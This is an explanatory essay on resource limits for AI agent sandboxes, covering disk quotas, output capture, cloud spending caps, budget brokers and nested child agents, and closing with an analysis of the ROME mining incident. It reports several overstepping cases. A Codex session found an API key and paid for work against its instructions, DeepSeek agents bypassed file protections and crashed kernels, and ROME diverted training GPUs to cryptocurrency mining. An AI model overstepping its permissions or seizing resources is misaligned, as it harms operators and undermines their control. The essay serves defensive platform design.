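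In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that run on a single graphics card could write inputs that crash programs with known bugs. The smallest model got into a loop that filled the writable disk during a preliminary evaluation run, not during training. The researchers then made most of the file system read-only and moved `/tmp` (limited to 8 GB) and `/root` (limited to 2 GB) into memory.

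The task folder stayed writable, and García-Carrasco and colleagues mention no size limit for it, so a loop that writes there could still fill the disk unless some other limit applies. The new limits also don't restrict how many crash inputs an agent can submit. Each run could last up to two hours with no cap on steps, so a loop that submits inputs and then deletes its files would continue until the time ran out.

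In a DeepSeek test with 8,192 containers on ten machines, each machine wrote about 600 GB to disk when the task images were already stored on it, an average of about 0.7 GB per container over roughly 35 minutes. A 20 GB quota would therefore leave an ordinary sandbox plenty of room, although the average is a poor guide to how much the largest tasks write.

Such a quota stops one sandbox from filling the disk, but many sandboxes together still can. DeepSeek's container test machines have 5.8 TB of local storage each, so 290 sandboxes using 20 GB each would fill it. A machine can hold more than ten times that many containers, and agents attempting the same task may well make the same mistake. DSec rejects new sandboxes when a machine is under critical pressure, but this doesn't shrink the existing ones.

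Some commands use far more disk space than they appear to. DSec, like many container platforms, gives each sandbox a read-only image with a writable layer on top. When a program changes a file from the image, the system first copies the file into the writable layer. With the usual settings, it does this even if the program changes only the file's owner. The Python images in DeepSeek's sample average 6 GB, so a single command that changes the owner of every file could add nearly 6 GB to the writable layer.

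Deleting files may not free any space on a full disk. Files that came with the sandbox's image remain in its read-only layer even after the agent deletes them. A deleted log file takes up space as long as a program has it open, so the agent also has to stop the program. An agent that doesn't know this may keep deleting files without clearing the error.

Cleanup commands carry their own risks. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* reports that agents on shared clusters ran `rm -f`, which deletes files without confirmation, 4.3 times as often as humans did. In 3.5% of uses of `rm -rf $VAR/`, the variable was empty, so the command targeted the root directory instead of the intended folder. Such a mistake usually ruins only one episode in a training sandbox, but it can destroy other people's files on a shared cluster.

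A disk can also run out of inodes, the records that describe files, while it still has free space. The common filesystem ext4 creates a fixed number of inodes when an engineer formats the disk. By default it creates one for every 16 KiB, or about 6.6 million on a 100 GiB disk. If each file fits in one 4 KiB block, the inodes run out when the disk is a quarter full. The error is again "No space left on device", but an agent that checks the free space with `df` will see 75 GiB available. It has to run `df -i` to find the cause.

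### Captured output

A platform has to collect a command's output to pass it to the policy. If the output never ends, it exhausts the memory or fills the disk, depending on where the platform stores it.

Yan and colleagues reproduced the memory problem on a development machine, in a container with a 2 GiB limit. An early version of Sandman's tool server kept all the output of a command that never stopped printing in memory. After 9.63 seconds, the kernel killed the server for using too much memory. The server was the container's first process, and when that process dies, the kernel ends every other process in the container. The agent would therefore lose its shell and any servers it had started.

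The current version keeps a limited amount of text, then reads and discards the rest. In the same test, the command ran until its normal timeout at 20.01 seconds, after the server had read 5,264 MiB. The agent would see only that the command had timed out.

Reading past the cap matters because a command normally sends its output through a pipe, which typically holds only 64 KiB of unread text. If the server stopped reading, the pipe would fill up and the command would wait. This would be harmless for an endless stream, but a long build that prints a lot would hang even if it was about to finish. If the server closed the pipe instead, the build would probably fail with an error. Reading and discarding the extra output lets the build finish, but an endless stream then uses some processor time until the timeout ends it.

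The command `yes` left tens of gigabytes of recorded output on DSec, an example of runaway disk use in production. At the rate in Sandman's test, about 263 MiB a second, a command would print 77 GiB in 300 seconds. A quota on the agent's own files may not cover these records if the platform stores them elsewhere, so the recording software needs its own cap. Huang and colleagues don't describe how DSec now limits these records.

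Shortening text can cause damage when another program treats it as complete. An early version of Sandman returned at most 2,000 lines when its file editor read a file, and the editor then wrote back only those lines. In a test of this fault, 408 edits deleted 655,315 lines, or about 1,600 per edit. The editor now reads the whole file and checks its length and checksum before writing, though the policy may still see a shortened version.

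### A package install that keeps growing

Installing software can use up several of these resources in turn. An install can grow far beyond what the agent expects, and an agent that retries after every failure can make it grow further. Its growth is limited, unlike a fork bomb's, because a package registry contains a finite number of packages. The following numbers are illustrative.

An agent needs one function from a machine-learning library and runs `pip install`. The library depends on other packages, which have dependencies of their own. If every package needs three others and the tree is four levels deep below the first package, the total is

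1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 packages

Real dependency trees are usually smaller because many packages depend on the same ones. But if the required versions conflict, pip may download several versions of the same package while it looks for a combination that works. It also caches downloaded archives, so the disk can hold both the archive and the unpacked files of each package.

One of the packages has no prebuilt version for this system, so pip compiles it from source. The build script starts one compiler per visible core. On a machine with 192 visible cores and 500 MB per compiler, the build needs 96 GB of memory. The sample session in the DSec report has a limit of 4,096 MB, enough for about eight compilers. When the build exceeds the limit, the kernel kills one of the compilers, and a message about this appears in a long build log. An agent that mistakes the failure for a fault in the package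 may try another version, which fails for the same reason.

Now suppose that the agent limits the build to two compilers. This fits in memory but takes so long that the command times out. The platform kills pip before it can delete its temporary files. The first attempt leaves 3 GB in the cache and 5 GB of temporary files, and each later attempt reuses the cache but leaves another 5 GB. After k attempts, the disk holds

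3 + 5k GB

Three attempts use 18 GB. The fourth reaches a 20 GB quota and fails because the disk is full. The agent now has to solve an error unrelated to its original problem, a slow build. If it deletes everything and starts again, it has to download the 3 GB again.

A quota can't stop this last loop, because it only limits what a sandbox holds at once. An agent can download, fail and clean up any number of times without exceeding its quota. Only a limit on time, steps or network traffic ends the loop. The downloads also add up across sandboxes. If each of the 32,000 sandboxes in a large DeepSeek job fetches 3 GB, the package servers have to deliver 96 TB.

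Training platforms can avoid much of this by installing software before the episode starts. Du and colleagues put the test dependencies into the task image. If the image lacks the agent software and grading tools, they mount these as read-only folders so sandboxes don't have to reinstall them. When LEGO-RL has to build an environment itself, it uses fixed package versions and stops at the first error. Its sandboxes unpack packages into a memory-backed folder, which reduces load on the local disk but uses memory.

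DSec can also allow or block each package registry for each task. The sample session allows Python packages from PyPI and blocks JavaScript packages from NPM. DeepSeek does this mainly to stop agents from finding solutions online, since some had installed newer releases of a package to look for the function they were supposed to write. The same rules also prevent runaway installs from a blocked registry.

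Checking packages individually protects less well against storage growth than a hard limit does. The agent in *Closing the empirical loop* screens each package for security, for instance by looking for misspelled names that imitate popular packages. A trustworthy package can still be very large, so the system also needs its hard limit on storage.

Neither Yan and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report a runaway install. Prepared images and network rules may be preventing them, or such installs may end in timeouts and full-disk errors that nobody counts separately.

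### What quotas cannot cover

The kernel enforces process and memory limits, so they stop working if it crashes. The `grep` search on DSec caused such a crash. It started at the root directory and reached `/proc`, whose files are not stored on disk. The kernel generates their contents when a program reads them. Reading one of these files, `/proc/kpagecgroup`, which lists the control group each page of memory belongs to, triggered the bug that crashed the kernel.

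Searching all files for some text is reasonable, and the agent did not need to exceed a quota to crash the kernel. A kernel crash stops every container that uses that kernel, including those well within their limits.

Other agents damaged DeepSeek's systems in similar ways. In a security task, one agent was supposed to send attack commands to a separate virtual machine but ran them in its own container, which crashed the kernel there. Another tried to get around file protections by swapping the contents of two files with a low-level command. This corrupted the filesystem's records and forced the filesystem to shut down. Programs that need to save a file then fail much as they would on a full disk, but freeing space does not help.

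DeepSeek limits the damage by running its containers inside virtual machines, which have their own kernels. A crash then affects the containers in one virtual machine but not the physical machine underneath. DSec can also keep different users' sandboxes apart so one user's agent doesn't crash another user's, though fewer sandboxes then fit on each machine. Access rules can block particular files, but Huang and colleagues emphasise that such rules are not a general defence against kernel bugs, because somebody must first know which file is dangerous.

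A more thorough solution is to run every sandbox in a small virtual machine, or microVM, with its own kernel. An agent that crashes its kernel then ends only its own episode. But microVMs need more memory and start more slowly than containers. DeepSeek has run 3,200 containers stably on one machine, compared with 800 microVMs. It uses microVMs mainly for security tasks and computer use. Most of its software-engineering tasks run in containers, where a bug like the one that `grep` triggered can still end many episodes at once.

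## Cloud purchases, child agents and spending caps

Deleting a sandbox ends its processes and frees its memory and disk space, but it doesn't cancel anything the agent bought elsewhere. If an agent rents a server from a cloud provider, the server runs on the provider's machines, and the provider charges for it until someone shuts it down. The sandbox's quotas don't cover that server either, so an agent can spend thousands of dollars while its sandbox is almost idle.

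### Servers that outlive the agent

In the most detailed published case, from May 2026, an operator told a deployed agent to index DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the operator gave the agent full access to an account at AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent decided it needed five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers and other services, to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second. People who discussed the case later estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough.

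The agent described its servers in a template for CloudFormation, an AWS service that creates everything in a template as one unit, called a stack. It then applied the template repeatedly, creating another copy of the stack each time. The leftover servers added to the bill every hour. The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30.

These figures come from Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). Kelly, who writes for the software vendor Waxell, notes that they rest on Lan Tian's account and the operator's own statements, and that outsiders can't check the underlying records. The operator was asking for donations when they reported the bill, which is a reason for some caution. Other people may have added to the cost, because Lan Tian also describes attempts to waste the agent's AWS traffic and to trap it in "tarpits",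 services that keep a bot busy, though the operator blamed the repeated deployments.

A timeout can make this kind of waste worse. An agent might rent a server for a test and plan to delete it as its last step. If the episode times out first, the platform stops the agent and deletes the sandbox, perhaps along with the only record of the server's name. An expiring credential can cause the same problem. The DN42 agent mentioned that its AWS key would expire the following week. Once a key expires, the agent can't use it to rent more servers or to delete the existing ones, which keep running. A platform that lets agents rent servers therefore needs its own list of them outside the sandbox, and its own permission to shut them down.

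Money also differs from memory or processor time because the platform can't take it back. When a process exits, another can use its memory, but only the provider can refund a payment. AWS cut the DN42 bill by 71%, to $1,894, but had no obligation to do so. OpenAI gave no refund in either of the two cases described below.

All the spending incidents in this section involve deployed agents. They show how an agent can run up a bill but not how often this happens in training. ROME, an agent that diverted GPUs during its training, bought nothing and used machines its developers already had.

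### Late billing data

AWS's cost data lag behind actual spending by up to 24 hours, as InfoQ reports. AWS Budgets, the service that sends spending alerts and can trigger automatic responses, works from the same delayed data. In the meantime the agent can keep spending, so

overshoot = spending rate × delay

The delay runs from when the agent reaches the threshold to when someone or something stops it. It includes the time the data take to arrive and the time taken to act on them.

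The DN42 agent spent $6,531.30 in about 24 hours, an average of $272 an hour. At that rate, it would have passed a $100 alert threshold after 22 minutes. If the alert had then taken 24 hours to arrive, the agent would have spent $6,631 by that time. This is slightly more than the actual bill, so the alert would have come too late to help.

Other agents spend much faster. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security firm Mandiant, describes an accounting agent that made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) puts the charges at about $50,000, or roughly $3.33 per call, and adds that the loop disrupted business transactions. According to Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), the agent was reconciling anomalies in a financial-services company's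 ledger when it encountered a corrupted null value. The tool that should have formatted the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct it. Neither account names the company, so outsiders can't check the figures.

High spending can also be intentional. Tom's Hardware reports that about 100 instances of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which three people ran for the open-source project OpenClaw, used $1.3 million of model calls in 30 days, including $19,985.84 on one day. OpenAI covered the cost. The following table applies the formula to all three cases, on the assumption that each agent or group continues at the same rate:

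| Case | Spending per hour | Overshoot after 5 minutes | After 1 hour | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 agent | $272 | $23 | $272 | $6,531 |
| About 100 Codex instances | $833 | $69 | $833 | $19,986 |
| Accounting agent | $50,000 | $4,167 | $50,000 | $1,200,000 |

The accounting agent spent about as much in a minute as the 100 Codex instances spent in an hour. A one-day delay might be tolerable for the DN42 agent if the operator can afford a few thousand dollars, but it would not be for the accounting agent.

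The formula gives too low a figure if the spending rate is still rising. Suppose a stack of servers costs $20 an hour and an agent adds another stack every hour. It pays for one stack in the first hour, two in the second and so on, so after 24 hours it has spent

$20 × (1 + 2 + … + 24) = $20 × 300 = $6,000

At this point the agent has 24 stacks, which together cost $480 an hour. The formula predicts an overshoot of $11,520 over the next 24 hours, but if the agent keeps adding stacks, it spends $17,520.

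Faster billing data only helps if someone checks it. Jacobs, in *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project*, relays a Financial Times report about a project that used a language model to match author information with product listings. The project went 860% over budget, which implies an original budget of about $190,000, and nobody noticed for five months. No agent bought anything on its own in this case. The billing data must have been available for nearly all of those five months, so most of the delay came from people not checking it.

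### Alerts

An alert is the weakest guard because it reports spending without stopping the agent. It works better when triggered by the purchase rather than the billed cost. AWS records a request to rent a server within minutes, long before the charge appears in the billing data. If someone had received an alert about the DN42 agent's servers and shut them down within ten minutes, the servers would have cost about $45 at the average rate.

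*My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), by a developer who posts as dev112, describes an alert that looked like a cap. In July 2026 the developer split a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions on a flat-rate subscription and told each to continue until its batch was complete. One session used up its subscription allowance. It then wrote programs that called OpenAI's API, which charges per token, using a key it could read in the project's configuration file. In one day the programs made 1,917 requests, used 62.2 million tokens and cost about $453.

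The developer had set a $600 monthly spending limit for the organisation, with alerts at 80% and 100%, but the month's bill was $812.47. The developer concluded that the limit had worked as a notification, though an outsider can't see how OpenAI implements it. The post is better documented than most such stories because it includes extracts from the session's transcript and figures from the billing export, but it is still one customer's account.

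The programs were doing the work the developer had asked for, so this is not a clear case of runaway consumption. The developer objected to the agent's decision to pay for the work. A monitor for loops or repeated commands would probably have flagged nothing.

### Restricted credentials and provider quotas

The Codex session found its key in the folder where it was working, and its instructions prohibited the ChatGPT website but didn't mention the API. The developer now tells agents not to use any paid service and recommends keeping keys out of their reach, so that an agent that doesn't follow instructions still can't use them to spend money.

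If an agent needs a credential, the operator can restrict what it buys. AWS lets an organisation block expensive server types for a whole account, so that requests for them return an error. The operator can also limit a key to a particular model. InfoQ describes a small agency whose application was supposed to use a cheap model and cost less than $100. Its keys gave access to every model on Bedrock, AWS's service for language models, and outside attackers who stole them ran up $14,000 in charges in a day. An agent in a loop could have used the same permissions.

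These restrictions limit the price of each purchase but not the number of purchases. An agent that can't rent one large server may still be able to rent a thousand small ones. Provider quotas address this by limiting how much an account can use at once. The DN42 agent's first five servers had 240 virtual processors in total, so a quota of 32 would have been too low for even one of them.

A server quota limits how fast an agent can spend, but not how much it spends in total. If a virtual processor costs five cents an hour, a quota of 32 limits spending to $1.60 an hour, but running all 32 for 30 days costs $1,152. A limit on API calls works the same way. The accounting agent made about 250 calls a minute and spent $50,000 an hour. At ten calls a minute, it would have spent about $2,000 an hour, which would have given people more time to notice the loop but wouldn't have stopped it.

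### Prepaid balances

A prepaid balance can stop an agent completely, because the provider refuses further requests when the money runs out. Automatic top-ups remove this protection. Albergotti (2026), in *AI makes mistakes, too*, describes how he asked Codex to revive an old project and then travelled for two weeks. The agent got stuck in a loop, reviewing the same data repeatedly. Each time the balance ran low, OpenAI charged his card another $5, on some days more than 20 times. He had never set a limit on the top-ups, and about 100 of them came to just under $500.

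The developer with the ten Codex sessions had the same problem, with fewer but larger recharges. OpenAI recharged the account three times during the incident, for a total of $329.25. The developer's monthly recharge limit of $600 did not prevent these recharges.

Even without automatic refills, a prepaid balance is a crude cap. Everything that uses the account shares the balance, so a looping agent can use it up and stop a company's ordinary applications. The cap also covers only one provider. In the Codex incident, the session's programs could use either OpenAI or Google, and the agent ran up charges with both. Giving each agent its own prepaid account and no other keys avoids both problems.

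### A broker that reserves money

The strongest guard is a broker, a program that holds the credentials and makes every purchase on the agents' behalf. An agent sends the broker a request, and the broker approves it only if

money spent + money reserved + worst-case cost of the request ≤ cap

If the request fits, the broker reserves its worst-case cost and makes the purchase. When the actual cost is known, the broker records it as spent and releases the rest of the reservation. The broker uses its own prices instead of waiting for the provider's billing data, so the 24-hour delay doesn't matter as long as those prices are correct.

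In the Codex incident, the average request had about 29,000 input tokens and 3,100 output tokens, but the first version of the program allowed up to 24,000 output tokens. Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent* gives prices of $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Amazon's Ergo model. At those prices, the average request would cost about 4 cents, and one that used the full output allowance would cost about 10 cents. If $20 remains under the cap and the broker reserves 10 cents for each request, it can approve about 200 at once, although about 500 average requests would fit. It can approve more as the first ones finish and release their reservations.

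The broker also has to approve each retry separately or reserve enough for every attempt a request is allowed. The program in the Codex incident allowed three attempts per request by default, and a provider may charge for an attempt even if the response never arrives.

The worst-case cost of a server is harder to calculate, because a server runs until something shuts it down. The broker therefore has to set a time limit. For example, it could reserve two hours' rent and shut the server down after two hours. It also has to account for the cost of data traffic. Each of the DN42 agent's servers could send 22.5 gigabits per second, or about 10,000 gigabytes an hour. If outgoing traffic costs five cents a gigabyte, one such server could add about $500 an hour to the bill. A broker that can't limit this traffic can't calculate the worst-case cost and should refuse the request.

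AWS has announced a partial version of such a broker. Its Bedrock Gateway gives each user, group or application a dollar budget, and Goldstuck reports that it enforces the budget before a request reaches a model. Companies can choose whether reaching the limit triggers an alert or stops spending. An agent with a key for another provider could still spend money there, and the gateway's budgets for model calls don't limit server rentals.

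The Codex incident shows why the broker must be the only route to paid services. The subscription limit stopped the session, but the programs Codex had written ran as separate processes and called the API directly. Because these calls bypassed Codex, its request log contained none of them, and a spending check inside the agent's software would have missed them too. The developer found them on the billing dashboard. A trainer could also subtract the cost of purchases from the reward, but this would make purchases less likely without blocking any particular one.

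### Several agents and one balance

The reserved money in the broker's rule matters as soon as two agents share a cap. Suppose the cap is $100, agents have already spent $90, and ten agents each want to buy something for $8. Any one purchase would bring the total to $98, which is under the cap. Without reservations, if the broker checks all ten requests before the first purchase appears in the total, it approves all of them, and the total reaches $170.

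In general, if n requests pass the check at the same time and each costs at most c, the total can exceed the cap by up to

(n − 1) × c

A single agent that makes one purchase at a time cannot exceed the spending cap. But one DeepSeek job can request up to 32,000 sandboxes at once, and if each made a 10-cent purchase at the same time, together they could exceed the cap by about $3,200.

If the broker reserves money for each request, it approves the first and sets aside $8. The second would bring the total to $90 + $8 + $8 = $106, so the broker refuses it or makes it wait. If the first purchase costs only $2, the broker releases the other $6 and can approve one more. The check and the reservation have to happen as a single step that no other request can interrupt. Otherwise two requests can both pass the check before the broker reserves money for either, and spending can still exceed the cap.

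If an agent crashes after the broker has reserved money for it, the money may stay reserved and block other agents' purchases. The broker could release it after a timeout, but the crashed agent's purchase may still have gone through. Kubernetes similarly kept creating sandboxes at Amazon after the programs that requested them had stopped waiting. To be safe, the broker should ask the provider first and release the money only when the provider confirms that there is no charge. Giving each purchase a unique identifier lets the broker ask about the right one and keeps it from buying the same thing twice.

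### Agents that start other agents

An agent can also increase its spending by delegating work. OpenAI offers an "ultra" mode for GPT-5.6 that uses subagents, or child agents, for complex tasks. This is a normal way to work faster, but the number of agents grows quickly if the children can start children of their own. If every agent starts k children and this continues for d levels, the last level alone contains kᵈ agents. With four children per agent and five levels, that is

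4⁵ = 1,024 agents

If an agent starts four child agents, and each new agent does the same until there are five generations of children, the whole tree has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 agents, including the first. With a cap of $5 per agent, the tree can spend $6,825 without any agent exceeding its cap.

The number of agents grows much faster if parents replace slow children without stopping them. Suppose each agent decides that its four children have taken too long and starts four replacements while the originals keep working. Each agent now has eight children, and the last level has 8⁵ = 32,768 agents, 32 times as many as before.

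Child agents that start children of their own can multiply like a fork bomb, but a process limit may not stop them. The models behind the child agents usually run on other machines, and the children may have their own sandboxes, each with its own process limit. Limiting the depth of the tree or the number of children per agent helps, but a limit of four children per agent and five levels below the first agent still allows 1,365 agents in total.

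A more reliable method is to make every parent pay for its children from its own budget. If the first agent has $100 and each agent splits its whole budget equally among four children, an agent five levels below the first receives less than 10 cents. The tree of agents can still become large, but it can't spend more than $100. A minimum budget also limits the tree's size. If the platform requires at least 50 cents for every agent, no more than 200 agents can hold a budget at once.

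DSec applies a similar principle to computing resources. Huang and colleagues describe a system of projects, each with a resource quota and rules about who may do what. An agent with the necessary permission can create a subproject, give it part of the parent project's quota and let other agents manage it. Subprojects can contain their own subprojects, but at every level a subproject's quota can't exceed its parent's, and an agent can't grant a permission it doesn't have. Human users go through the same interface and checks.

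If a project has a quota of 1,000 processor cores and an agent gives 400 of them to a subproject, nothing inside that subproject can use more than 400. Checking each subproject's quota against the parent's is not enough, because four subprojects with 1,000 cores each would all pass. The platform also has to count their combined use against the parent's quota. Huang and colleagues write that agents delegate "part of the parent quota", which suggests that DSec does this, but they don't explain the accounting.

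With a nested spending cap, the broker also has to subtract a child's spending from the parent's budget permanently. When an agent deletes a subproject, its processor cores become available again, and the agent can keep reusing them for new subprojects indefinitely without exceeding the quota. With money, the parent can recover only what the child hasn't spent.

In training, the levels above the agent also need caps. If a job runs 32,000 episodes and each may spend $5, the job may spend $160,000 even without child agents. Many episodes may also reach their limits at the same time, since parallel attempts at one task can make the same expensive mistake. A broker for such a job would approve a purchase only if it fits the budgets of the child agent, the episode and the whole job.

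## The ROME mining case: accident or resource-seeking

The agents that ran up large bills were all finished systems. The best-known case from training involves cryptocurrency mining, in which computers run long calculations to earn digital currency. *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a 36-page report on ROME, an open-source model with 30 billion parameters, describes the case in two paragraphs. Teams affiliated with the Chinese internet company Alibaba built ROME to work as an agent on programming and other computer tasks.

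The published evidence is too thin to show that the agent was trying to gain money or computing power, and several other explanations fit it about as well. Many readers drew that conclusion because a cryptocurrency miner has an obvious purpose, whereas fork bombs and full disks usually result from mistakes.

### How the team traced the mining

The firewall of Alibaba's cloud service flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to reach internal systems, and others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a misconfigured network rule or a break-in. But the violations recurred in several runs, with no clear pattern in their timing.

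When the team compared the alert times with its training records, it found that the unusual traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. The developers report that the agent opened an outbound connection to an external machine, and that GPUs they had provisioned mined cryptocurrency, which took computing power from training and raised costs. The task prompts contained no instructions to do any of this.

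The match in timing is weak evidence by itself, because some agent is nearly always running a command. Suppose a server holds 100 sandboxes and each spends 3% of its time on commands, which is within the range that *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* reports. The chance that at least one is running a command at any given moment is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

An alert unrelated to the agents would therefore coincide with some agent's command most of the time. The logs are stronger evidence, because they can show which commands the agent wrote. But the developers published no extracts, so outsiders can't tell whether the agent wrote a command to start a miner or installed an ordinary-looking package that contained one.

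### The response

The team searched all its logs for similar problems and sorted them into three groups: safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness. It then collected, bought and generated examples of risky situations. It also built a red-teaming system, which looked for an agent's weaknesses by hiding traps in ordinary tasks, through the prompt, the files in a repository or the tools. A code-editing task, for example, might tempt the agent to change protected system files as a shortcut. Finally, the team produced example episodes without such problems for later training.

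*Let It Flow* does not report any measurements of this work's effect. Its evaluations cover programming, tool use and general tasks such as online shopping, but none measures unsafe behaviour or checks whether the mining recurred. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the researchers also placed tighter restrictions on the model, but the researchers' own account of the incident describes only new data and tests.

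### Missing records and invented motives

The developers don't give the number of mining episodes, the GPU-hours lost or the cost. They don't identify the tasks involved or publish a full record of any episode. It is also unknown whether the mining earned anything, or whether episodes with mining scored higher than those without it.

It is not even certain which model did the mining. The developers write that the behaviour arose during reinforcement learning and that they checked their "RL traces", which suggests the model was ROME. But their account is in the part of the report about preparing training data, and begins with the team running tasks to produce example episodes. The team used several agent programs with different language models for that work. One stage of ROME's training used episodes from stronger models, including Claude and a 480-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder.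 If one of those models did the mining, ROME's reinforcement learning did not cause it.

Press reports filled some of these gaps with motives that the developers do not document. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026), the agent apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* presents mining as a way to achieve a high reward.

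Other reports changed the facts of the incident. heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* claims that the developers ruled out injected instructions and other manipulation. The developers wrote only that the task prompts didn't ask for mining, which leaves open whether a file or web page did. grith's *Alibaba's AI Agent Hijacked GPUs and Dug Reverse SSH Tunnels*, from a company that sells security software for agents, adds that the agent accessed cloud billing accounts. The developers reported nothing like this.

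The developers' wording encouraged some of this speculation. They call the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. An instrumental action is a means to a goal, while a side effect doesn't serve the goal, so the phrase leaves unclear whether mining was useful to the agent.

### The resource-seeking argument

Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the incident to "convergent instrumental goals", the term for intermediate goals that help with many different final goals. Applied to ROME, the argument has four premises:

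1. More resources help with many different goals.
2. The agent could obtain resources by mining.
3. Mining raised the agent's reward.
4. Training therefore made mining more likely.

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced goal-directed systems will tend to acquire resources unless their designers counteract the tendency. Every computation and physical action uses resources such as energy, matter, space and time, so a system with more of them can usually do more towards its goal, whatever the goal is.

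Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a mathematical result about a related idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They define the power of a state s as an average, over many possible reward functions R, of how well the best policy can do from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*_R(s) − R(s)]

Here V*_R(s) is the total reward that the best policy for R collects from s onwards. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent receives it whatever it does next. The fraction in front keeps values comparable when γ changes.

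Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. One leads to a single final state, and the other leads to a room from which the agent can reach any of three. If the rewards for these four states are independent draws from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best one, so there is a 3/4 probability that the best policy uses the second door. The theorem extends this to more complicated environments. If one choice offers copies of all the options that another offers, plus others, then for most reward functions the best policy takes the choice with more options.

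The theorem assumes a finite number of states, an agent that sees the full state, and an optimal policy. ROME saw only the output of its commands, and it was far from optimal, solving 24.72% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. Turner and Tadepalli later extended the result to some policies that aren't optimal in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). But a result about most reward functions doesn't show what a policy will do under one particular reward, and ROME's reward depended on passing tests. It also isn't clear that mining leaves an agent with more options, since it uses GPU time that could have served other purposes.

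Mining would also be an odd strategy for an agent that needed computing power, because it uses computing power to produce money. A GPU earning $1 a day would make only about one cent in 17.4 minutes, the median lifetime of an agent container at DeepSeek. To benefit, the agent would have to receive the money before the episode ended and find something useful to buy with it, and the developers mention no purchase.

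The premise that the agent could obtain resources has more direct support, since the developers report that mining ran on their GPUs. However, they had already provisioned these GPUs, so the agent diverted existing resources rather than acquiring new ones. Whether it also gained money depends on whether the mining paid out, and to whom.

The weakest premise is that mining raised the reward. In reinforcement learning, ROME received a positive reward only if its work passed all the unit tests, and there is no obvious way mining could help code pass them. The team added the test files only after the agent had finished, so the agent couldn't have used them. The team also removed tasks whose results depended on unreliable outside services, which left fewer tasks where money might have helped.

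The developers write that the behaviours "were not required for task completion under the intended sandbox constraints". This counts against the premise but doesn't refute it, because a behaviour can help with a task without being required for it. For example, an agent may be able to finish a task without extra processor time but finish more often with it. To show that mining had a similar effect, the developers would have to compare scores on the same tasks with and without mining.

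This comparison also determines whether training made mining more likely. ROME's training algorithm builds on REINFORCE, an older method that doesn't compare attempts within a group as GRPO does. When an episode passes its tests, the update gives credit to every step, though less to steps further from the end. A mining command in a successful episode would therefore get some credit even if it contributed nothing. But episodes without mining also succeed and get credit. In a simplified model with a single choice between mining and not mining, the average push towards mining is

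p × (1 − p) × (success rate with mining − success rate without mining)

where p is the probability of mining. If both success rates are 40%, the average push is zero.

A chance success can still make mining more likely for a while. Suppose p is 1%, and one of 100 episodes contains mining. In this model, a success with mining adds 0.99 to the push, and each success without it subtracts 0.01. If about 40 of the other 99 episodes pass, the total is about +0.59 when the mining episode passes and about −0.40 when it fails. Over many episodes, these effects cancel out unless mining improves the success rate.

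The developers saw no clear pattern over time in the alerts. This is some evidence that training did not steadily strengthen mining, because the alerts should then have become more frequent as a run went on. However, the developers gave only a loose description, not a measured rate.

### Rival explanations

The agent may have imitated mining scripts in its training data. The team collected code from about one million public repositories, and public code includes mining programs and instructions for running them. Live Science also suggests that ROME may have learned about mining from its data. On this explanation, something in a task resembled situations where people run miners, and the model reproduced what usually comes next.

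The mining may also have come from undirected exploration, and Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* reports a version of this explanation. A policy chooses its commands partly at random, so unlikely ones eventually appear. ROME's training used more than a million recorded episodes. If one in 100,000 contained a mining attempt, there would be about ten attempts, even if mining had never improved a score.

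Chance alone is unlikely to produce a working miner, though, because the agent has to get several steps right in a row. It would need to have learned the sequence, probably from existing code. Imitation and exploration are therefore compatible explanations, since the agent could have learned how to mine from its training data and then done so in a few episodes because of random sampling.

A contaminated task or package could produce the same logs without the agent deciding to mine. The team drew on more than 20,000 repositories to build programming tasks. Software packages can run code during installation, so an agent might start a miner with a routine `pip install`. A commenter on sfv's post on the forum LessWrong suggested this explanation. The developers mention security checks on their data, but the review steps they describe mainly check whether tasks are solvable and tests are sound.

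The same commenter suggested that an outside attacker was responsible, arguing that remote access is very useful to an attacker but almost useless to an agent already running inside Alibaba's cloud. Attackers often install miners on machines they break into. Alibaba Cloud's *Cloud Security Posture Report* (2025) lists mining among the likely consequences of attacks on a vulnerable business application. Microsoft (2026) found that attackers had installed miners in at least one of three compromises of AI systems it observed.

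If the logs do show the agent starting the relevant steps, they are evidence against an ordinary break-in. They wouldn't rule out all outside interference, because other programs can sometimes run commands inside a sandbox, as they could at Amazon.

Each explanation predicts something different, and the team may already have many of the records needed to compare them:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Records that would help |
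|---|---|---|
| Resource-seeking | Mining episodes score higher, and mining becomes more common during training | Scores with and without mining, and the agent's written reasoning |
| Imitation | The commands closely resemble public scripts or tutorials | The exact commands and files the agent wrote |
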